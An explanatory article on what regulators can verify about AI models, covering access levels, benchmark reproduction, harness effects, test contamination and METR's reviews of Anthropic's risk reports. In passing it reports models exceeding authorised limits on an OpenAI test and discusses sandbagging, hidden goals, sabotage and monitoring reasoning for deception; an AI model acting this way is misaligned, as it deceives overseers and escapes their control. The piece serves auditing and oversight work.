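# What regulators can and cannot verify about AI models: inspecting the model before release versus auditing the company's published claims

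## What does an AI audit check, and what kinds of claim do companies publish?

An AI audit independently examines an AI model, the company's practices, or the company's claims about the model against a stated criterion. The models are mostly large language models, which run chatbots and coding agents. When a company releases one, it usually issues a system card, which reports its tests, results and safeguards, and a press release with the highlights. Some companies also publish risk reports, which are periodic written arguments about how dangerous their models are, often with a fuller private version. A published claim is any public statement about a model or its safety that a company makes in one of these documents.

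A regulator who wants to know whether a model is safe can study the model before release, or check the company's published claims against its files and the model's behaviour. The two approaches need different access, staff and legal powers, and the regulator learns different things from each.

### Weights and activations

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that slightly improves the model's predictions. The weights don't change after training stops. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports experiments with models including Llama 70B, which has about 70 billion weights.

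Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. For example, a unit with weights 0.8 and −0.5 that receives the inputs 3 and 2 computes 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.4. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the sum is −0.2, which many units would replace with 0 because they pass on only positive values. The activation then changes from 1.4 to 0 even though the weights stay the same. A real model has many layers of such units. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input, and the last layer produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next.

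With an ordinary program, an inspector can often find the line responsible for a behaviour. If a bank's software turns down applicants under 18, the source code contains a comparison with the number 18. A language model that refuses to explain how to make nerve gas has no such line, because nobody wrote the rule. Training spread it over a great many weights, most of which also affect other things the model does, and no single weight means much apart from the others. The program that runs the model is short and readable, but it would be the same if the model complied. The inspector also cannot test every possible input, because there are far too many. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the internals of AI systems as "not well understood" and lists this among the reasons benchmark results give a limited view of a system.

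Researchers can partly interpret the weights, however. In internal inspection, they study weights and activations to learn what a model represents or aims at. One tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as lying, from a model's activations.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than twenty institutions, defines all three. An evaluation measures or characterises some property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. In system cards, the word nearly always has a narrower meaning, a test of what a model does or can do. Verification confirms whether one specific claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records,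 technology and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets a standard, or both.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims, because a company chooses what to claim. If a company claimed only to have thought about safety before launch, an auditor could verify that in an afternoon, but the public would learn almost nothing.

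Competent outsiders can also evaluate a model without verifying anything. METR (2026), an independent group that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reproduces METR's findings, including a footnote in which METR explains that it was collecting evidence about the model's ability to do AI research, and that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". In its summary, Anthropic describes the outside findings as consistent with its own assessment that the risk in this area is low. That is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily think METR had confirmed the assessment.

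*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a test and an audit. A test produces observations about behaviour under particular conditions, while an auditor has to judge whether the observations are enough and state the limits of that judgement. The paper is about robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working when conditions change, but its structure for an audit fits any subject: a claim, a scope (which system or component, under which conditions), some evidence, and a criterion for calling the claim supported. In the paper's example, the claim is that an image classifier keeps at least a stated accuracy when the pictures contain random noise of a stated severity. An auditor can add exactly that noise and measure the accuracy. A pass would not show how the classifier handles fog or blur, which are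 outside the scope.

Without an agreed criterion, two honest auditors can reach opposite verdicts from the same data. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in the American criminal justice system to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false alarm rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning roughly that defendants with the same risk score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Researchers later applied an auditing tool to the dispute and found that each side was right under its own definition of fairness.

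### What the auditor can see

The evidence an auditor can gather depends on how much access the company gives. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer does. Brundage and colleagues report that most current third-party evaluations work this way. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each candidate word, the reasoning it wrote before answering, or a sample of internal logs. White-box access includes the model's weights, activations and architecture (the layout of its layers).

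Outside-the-box access is access to what surrounds a model: training data, code, internal test results, logs, documents and staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, an earlier paper by Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), uses the term and points out that such material lets auditors scrutinise how a company developed a model and design better-aimed tests. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, has no glossary entry for the term, but it lists much of the same material without the label, including scoring rubrics, records of computing use, board minutes, approval emails and casual conversations with employees.

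The sources disagree about whether white-box access includes training data. Brundage and colleagues include it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the data. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues exclude data, along with code and documentation. Their division is the most useful one for a regulator because it separates what an auditor can learn from the model itself from what an auditor can learn only from the company. An auditor can have one kind of access without the other, for example by holding all the weights without knowing what data the model was trained on.

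Goyal and colleagues number the levels of access from black-box to white-box. Level 0 is the output alone, level 1 adds the model's raw scores or word probabilities, level 2 adds the activations of the last hidden layer, and later levels add earlier layers, back to the first. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* instead gauges the strength of access by how close an auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, ignoring limits on resources. That is a major reason companies resist giving stronger access. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it at least yields concrete evidence about the specific system. Brundage and colleagues link deeper access to higher AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale of confidence.

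According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have something in between. Academic researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users have black-box access.

### Five kinds of published claim

The press release below is invented, as are the company, Northmere, and its model, Tern 4. Each of its five sentences is a different kind of claim, and real companies publish longer and more careful versions of all five.

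> *Invented press release*
>
> 1. Tern 4 refused 97 per cent of the requests in a public test of harmful prompts.
> 2. The model we are releasing today is the model we tested.
> 3. Tern 4 has no hidden goals.
> 4. Independent experts tested Tern 4 for four weeks before release.
> 5. AI speeds up Northmere's own research by less than a factor of two.

The 97 per cent is a test score, which means somebody sent the model prompts and tallied its replies. Such a score applies to the particular set-up tested. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with identical weights, but Fable has additional safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity requests that Mythos will answer for vetted users. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Northmere's sentence omits the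 safeguards and instructions used in the test. Even a precise score can be a weak basis for comparing models. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 and an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, scored 160.73, but their 95 per cent confidence intervals, 158.20 to 169.00 and 157.35 to 167.11, largely overlap.

A company makes an identity claim when it says that the model it is releasing is the model it tested. The claim covers the weights and, strictly speaking, the safeguards around them. It is not trivial, because a company saves many snapshots of a model during training and keeps variants for special purposes. Anthropic states that the results in its card come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. For biological risks, for example, expert testers worked with a "helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5.1, which has no safeguards. Anthropic suspects that the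 weaknesses they found were somewhat more pronounced in that variant than in the released model, but it still considers the results relevant, with modestly reduced confidence. Outside testers face the same difficulty. METR (2026) dates its observations on the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch, and in a later report it calls the snapshot it had evaluated "Model 3 Early".

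Other claims often depend on two models being the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch announcement of 9 November, describes the pair as "the same underlying model". When Anthropic launched an earlier pair in June, it used the same premise to conclude that Fable 5 would show little misaligned behaviour, such as deception, because its automated tests had found little in Mythos 5.

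"Tern 4 has no hidden goals" is a claim of absence, and it too is about the weights, because a hidden goal would be something training had left in them, whether or not it had ever shown up in an output. Companies rarely make this claim so directly. Anthropic writes that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 "did not find any instances of sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test) or any long-term strategic deception. Strictly read, that is a claim about records of what the monitors flagged in the conversations they covered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, comes closer to Northmere's sentence. One of its numbered claims is that severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) unknown to the company is "very unlikely". The report supports this with four sub-claims and rates the danger only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in each,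 so the "very" presumably comes from combining them.

The claim of four weeks of independent testing is a process claim, which an auditor would check against the contract, the access logs and the testers' own notes. For Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for 10 business days and used it for "a small number of evaluations" to complement its main evidence, which was largely information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. "Independent experts tested the model for two weeks" would be a fair headline for this work, but it would leave out most of what a regulator would want to know.

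In the last sentence of the press release, the company estimates how much faster its staff do research with AI than they would without it. Safety documents include such estimates because AI that greatly speeds up AI research could bring on dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.1 card that it saw no "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its progress, and repeated the judgement three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. It omitted many of the internal measures behind this judgement from the public version of the risk report because it considers them sensitive.

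Estimates of this kind vary greatly with what one measures. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about an earlier model, Mythos Preview, they said on average that it made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that it sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. METR suspects that the staff overestimated. In early November METR published its own estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's figure as about 1.9, potentially as high as 3, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card that followed, and rejects Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the company's threshold. With a figure that close to two, the verdict can depend on what counts as progress and how long a speed-up must last before it is "sustained", neither of which Northmere's sentence specifies.

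## Which published claims can be checked by testing the model from outside?

A regulator with an ordinary customer's account can check claims about what a model does, such as Northmere's statement that Tern 4 refused 97 per cent of the requests in a public test. More access would hardly help with some subjects, such as fairness, where Goyal and colleagues found that audits gain little from a model's internals. The usual way to check a score is to run the test again. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors seldom repeat everything and instead choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

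### Running a benchmark again

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The auditor first has to obtain the questions, which is easy if they are public. Some outside organisations keep theirs private, and an auditor would need their cooperation. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps most of FrontierMath private, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps many of the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 private. In these games, the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

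Companies also report scores on tests they built themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, describes a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its authorised limits. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Outsiders cannot repeat that test until OpenAI gives them the tasks. OpenAI has another internal test, which measures how often a model makes things up. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, that the system card does not give the number of questions in that test.

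Next, the auditor has to match the model version and exact prompt the company used. The Frontier Model Forum reports that models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in wording, and that results can also be affected by the temperature setting, which controls how random the model's word choices are. It acknowledges that assessors often struggle to get a near-identical model and full documentation.

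The harness, the software that controls which tools a model can use and what it remembers between steps, matters at least as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol to the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and it deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, which it calls compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text.

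Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation gives results for six effort levels, each with the standard harness and with one adapted to OpenAI's models:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
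| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, reasoning effort changes the score by as much as 45 points, but more effort doesn't always raise it. Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the adapted harness, effort hardly affects the score. According to Forlini, OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and the published version gave 99.99. These figures are close to the results in the table for max and high effort respectively, so OpenAI may have switched to the better run. The announcement includes a disclaimer that scores are "the maximum at any effort".

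The number of tries can change a score even more. Suppose a model has a 25 per cent chance of solving each question on each try, and the grader counts a question as solved if any of four tries succeeds. The expected score is then 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent. If the model instead always solves the same quarter of the questions and never the rest, four tries still give 25 per cent. Real models fall between these cases, so an auditor who doesn't know how many tries the company allowed cannot correct the score with a formula.

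Then the auditor runs the test, which can be expensive. By its own figures, ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost almost $360,000.

Grading is harder when somebody has to decide whether a reply counts as a refusal than when every question has one right number. For example, Tern 4 might decline to give the recipe for a poison and then name the ingredients. If 6 replies out of 300 are like that, the score changes by 2 percentage points depending on whether the grader counts them as refusals. Companies often use a second model as the grader, and it may grade the same reply differently on a second run.

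### How far apart can two honest scores be?

The auditor's score will almost never equal the published one exactly. Suppose a company reports 25 per cent on 300 questions (75 right answers), and that the questions are a random sample from a large stock of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on the sample and the score the model would get on the whole stock. For a score p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 300) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

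If an auditor tests the model on 300 new questions of the same kind, the new score and the published score each have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference between them is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points, so a gap of less than about 7 points could easily be chance.

With the original 300 questions, the auditor can detect much smaller gaps, because the only remaining source of chance variation is the model's own randomness, not the choice of questions. If the model always solves 60 of the questions, never solves 210, and solves each of the other 30 half the time, its score still averages 25 per cent but varies from run to run by only about 0.9 points. Two runs would rarely differ by more than 2.5 points, so a gap of 5 would suggest that something in the set-up was different.

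The scores in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra kept changing after publication. Forlini compared archived copies and found that the figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest part of FrontierMath had gone from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then to 83. The test is probably small. All the published figures fit a set of 41 questions, on which 36, 32 and 34 right answers give 87.8, 78.0 and 82.9 per cent, and 40 give Astra's 97.6. If the set does have 41 questions, the drop of almost ten points amounts to four fewer right answers, and the standard error at 83 per cent is about 6 points.

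Astra's reported rate of made-up answers went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back to 4.2. People outside OpenAI can't tell whether chance explains these changes because they don't know how many questions the test used. If two separate samples of 500 questions gave those rates, the difference would be about two standard errors, which is borderline. With samples of 5,000, it would be more than six standard errors, which would effectively rule out chance.

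OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint (the saved snapshot of the model), the harness and the run. Only the variation between runs is noise in the statistical sense. A different checkpoint or harness can shift every run in the same direction, and an auditor cannot remove that effect by averaging repeated tests. One of the changes clearly had a systematic cause. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, a hacking test, rose from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent, and OpenAI said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy.

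### o3, Llama 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024 with a score of 25.2 per cent on FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The next-best model had scored about 2 per cent. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the o3 that OpenAI had just released and got around 10 per cent (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent independent test says try 10*).

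Epoch AI, quoted in GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), suggested several possible reasons for the 15-point gap between OpenAI's score and its own. OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing per question, or a different set of questions (180 problems from an early version of FrontierMath, while Epoch AI used a later version with 290). Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the gap is four times the combined standard error of 3.7 points (about 3.2 for OpenAI's score and 1.8 for Epoch AI's). The change of questions is not enough to explain the gap either, at least if the later version kept the original 180. OpenAI's score corresponds to about 45 solved problems, so the same system would have scored 15.5 per cent on the 290 problems even if it had failed every new one, which is still above the 10 per cent Epoch AI measured.

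The gap between the scores could still come from the harness, the computing or the model itself. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was "a different model tuned for chat/product use" and that every version on sale used less computing than the one it had tested. OpenAI had given some warning. At the launch its chief research officer, Mark Chen, attributed the score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", and according to Gülen the company's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The 25 per cent score probably came from a system that customers never got, so no customer could have confirmed it.

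Meta's Llama 4 caused a similar dispute in 2025 over a chat leaderboard, where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. Meta denied artificially boosting the scores, Forlini writes, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them. Meta admitted promoting scores from a different version than the one developers received, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. This difference was easier to discover than the o3 discrepancy because Meta had published the released version's weights, so anyone could run it.

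*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on the same leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. If the 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high, or about 5 points on a test with a standard error of 2.5 points. A regulator who saw only the published score could not tell how many others the company had discarded.

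In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, using settings adapted by OpenAI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3 per cent with the standard harness. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. OpenAI argues that it uses the adapted settings in its own products, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer can switch them on. Unlike the o3 score, the 100 per cent therefore reflects performance that customers can get. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface, which allows a consistent comparison between companies. It treats a model's performance with its provider's own features as a separate question, and after the September results it decided to publish both scores, with labels. Even so, ARC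 Prize's summary table, *Results*, lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00 per cent without naming the harness.

The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. In that summary table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72 per cent, behind GPT-6.2, but Faisal puts it ahead on the standard harness, with 81.2 per cent to Astra's 70.3. The private set that ARC Prize uses for scoring has 55 games, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a copy of one of the foundation's posts. ARC-AGI-3 scores are not simple counts of right answers, because they depend on how many moves a model needs compared with people. For scores between 0 and 100 per cent, though, the formula above still gives the largest possible standard error, which is about 6 points for Astra's 70.3 per cent. The 30-point difference between the harnesses is much larger. Fable's 11-point lead is less certain, because the combined standard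 error of the two scores could be as large as 8 points.

The worst mistakes come from comparing scores from different harnesses. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, many outlets compared its 99.9 per cent on the adapted harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard one. TNW made the same comparison, then corrected it. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, still about eight times Sol's score.

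### Leaked test questions

An auditor who uses the same settings and reproduces a score exactly can still be misled, because the model's training data may have included the test questions. Companies train models on text from the internet, where people post benchmark questions and often the answers. A model trained on this text can recall an answer instead of working it out. Running the test again won't reveal this, because the model can recall the same answers again.

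The best check from outside is to test the model on questions it cannot have seen. FrontierMath allows this to some extent. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and has the solutions to all but a held-back set. The public learned of OpenAI's funding only on the day the company announced o3's record score. Having the solutions does not mean that OpenAI trained on them, and comparing the model's scores on the held-back problems and the rest could provide only weak evidence either way. If 50 problems were held back and a model scored around 25 per cent, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 13 points, so a modest advantage from leaked answers would go unnoticed.

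Sometimes the drop in score is much larger. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but 39 per cent on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. Security researchers publish detailed accounts of old vulnerabilities, so Astra may have learned the answers from them. The new tasks may also just be harder. To separate the two explanations, an auditor would need old and new tasks of equal difficulty, perhaps matched by how long human experts take to solve them.

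A model's output can also reveal that it was trained on material from a benchmark. The ARC puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3 consist of grids of numbers, each of which stands for a colour. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, reports that models used the correct colours although nobody had told them the code. Evidently, their training data included ARC material. This does not prove that it included the private test questions, since the public practice puzzles use the same code, but familiarity with the format could still help.

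An outsider can find signs that test questions leaked into the training data but cannot rule it out. If the company trained on reworded questions, or on thousands of new ones made to resemble the test, even a fresh set of the same type would not expose it. To rule it out, the auditor would have to search the training data, which requires outside-the-box access.

Keeping the questions secret reduces the problem, but *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a commentary by a writer who had tried models on mathematics problems, argues that the public cannot interpret a score on questions it cannot see. A rise from 30 to 60 per cent might mean that a model had begun to reason like a researcher, or only that many of the problems were easier than their authors had thought. The questions also may not stay secret, because an auditor who tests a model on the company's own servers has to send the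 company the questions, and it could keep a copy.

### Claims about the company

Some published claims are about how a model was tested rather than how it behaves. A regulator could not learn from prompting Tern 4 whether independent experts tested it for four weeks, who they were or what Northmere let them see. Ordinary testing also can't confirm that the model on sale is the one Northmere tested, which takes other methods. Nor can it rule out a hidden goal, because the model may behave well on every prompt tried and still have a goal that none of them triggered.

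Outside testing can't check staff surveys either. The blog techtrenches.dev cites one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic asked sixteen technical staff whether the model, with three months of better harnesses, could more likely than not replace an entry-level researcher. After "follow-up clarification", none thought so. An outsider could judge the model's ability by giving it research tasks, but that would not reveal what the staff said before the clarification or how Anthropic asked the question.

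Northmere's last sentence, about how much AI speeds up its own research, has the same difficulty. An outside tester could time programmers with and without Tern 4, but the result would apply only to those programmers and their tasks. Northmere's staff may have better tools, stronger unreleased models and far more computing power. To check the factor of two, a regulator would need the company's project records and the calculation behind the estimate.

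## What have outsiders found when they compared public claims with company records?

Since 2025, METR has seen internal records at several AI companies and published some of what it found. In the best cases, its reviewers could compare the text a company published with a fuller private text, and check both against the underlying data and with the staff behind them. Comparing the two texts shows what the company left out, but a reviewer needs the data to check whether the private text is accurate.

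### The first reviews

METR's assessment of GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, relied on the company's word for several facts. METR looked for signs of deception in the reasoning the model wrote before answering. This only works if training hasn't taught the model to keep such signs out of its reasoning, and outsiders cannot see how a company trained its model. METR therefore asked OpenAI to confirm an assurance checklist, a set of statements about the model and its training that METR's conclusions depended on. Partly because of the answers, METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text of the assessment before publication. A checklist like this can't verify the answers, because a company that was mistaken about its own training would give the same answers as one that was right. But it puts specific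 statements on record that someone with access to the company's files could check later.

That autumn, Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had received in any earlier evaluation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared drafts of its report with and without redactions, so METR could see exactly which passages the public would not see. METR agreed with the company's conclusion.

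METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in much the same way the following March. The private version contained five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, and the company answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several steps of the argument weak without more analysis. It published one review of the 11 February version and another of a revised draft from 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the draft. Because METR published both reviews, readers can see what the first version got wrong.

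### A survey of sixteen people

There was a clearer mismatch in Anthropic's February 2026 general risk report. The company claimed that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the tests no longer revealed much, so the company relied mainly on the survey of sixteen staff to support its claim. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher.

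METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains what lay behind that sentence. Anthropic had given METR the list of questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff and some results from its internal monitoring. Five of the sixteen participants had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it had counted the missing answer as a no. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50 per cent.

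One missing answer out of sixteen hardly changes the risk, but the questionnaire had more serious weaknesses. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen people had thought the chance was 40 per cent, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. On the form, Anthropic also told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model belonged in a higher risk category, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, so if any of the other eleven had misread the question in the reassuring direction, nobody would have found out. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups, but it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

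METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically well before that point, for example if it ran and analysed all the experiments while people still chose the overall direction. By August Anthropic had updated its threshold for the automation of AI research to depend on the speed of progress.

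METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own testing of the model and by the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating any risky field of research. So the claim was probably true even though the published argument for it was poor. A regulator who only tested whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous would have found nothing wrong with the claim and would not have learned about the survey.

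The review took just over seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. METR again wrote two versions. It left the complaint about the missing answer out of the second version because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

### The factor of two

Northmere's claim that AI speeds up its research by less than a factor of two resembles a real one. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number matters because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which has two conditions according to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed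 much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic or see the unredacted results.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, says the private version of the report was less certain than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

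The public sentence matched the company's best guess, so it was not false. But many readers would take "not yet" to mean that the threshold was still some way off, and the private figures don't support that. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, there is about a 44 per cent chance that the true value is above 2. The chance is somewhat lower if the estimate tends to be too high, as Anthropic believed. Anthropic did warn in the public report that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, as quoted by SiliconANGLE. That warning told readers the company had become less sure, but not that its central estimate was almost at the threshold.

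METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". This is weaker than concluding that Anthropic had crossed it. As Cotra describes the rule, the company has to observe or expect a doubling, so it could argue that finding one plausible is not enough. But that would be a strange way to run an early warning, since the purpose is to act before the evidence is conclusive.

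The disagreement also came to light only when METR published its review, sixteen weeks after 15 July. That same week, Cotra reports, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

A smaller METR team reviewed another section of the August report, on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight because they relied solely on the internal version of the report. A reviewer with only that document can judge whether the argument is coherent and see what the public version omits, but has to trust the company's description of its own data. Anthropic could have vetoed this review too,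 and again made no redactions.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The review of the research section was part of a much larger investigation, which METR published the same day as its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and how staff used AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, mostly for data analysis. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR says it also received metrics on several stages of training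 and forecasts for a future model.

METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer. Brinsa reports that the team worked from records and interviews, with more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Documents and correspondence also revealed the earlier discrepancies. Studying the weights of Opus 4.6 would not have revealed that one employee had not answered a survey question, or that the speed-up given in a private report was just below two.

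Most of the team, but not all, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That summary omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. How far the gains extend to open-ended research is much less certain.

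The main evidence METR could publish is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Under other assumptions, METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

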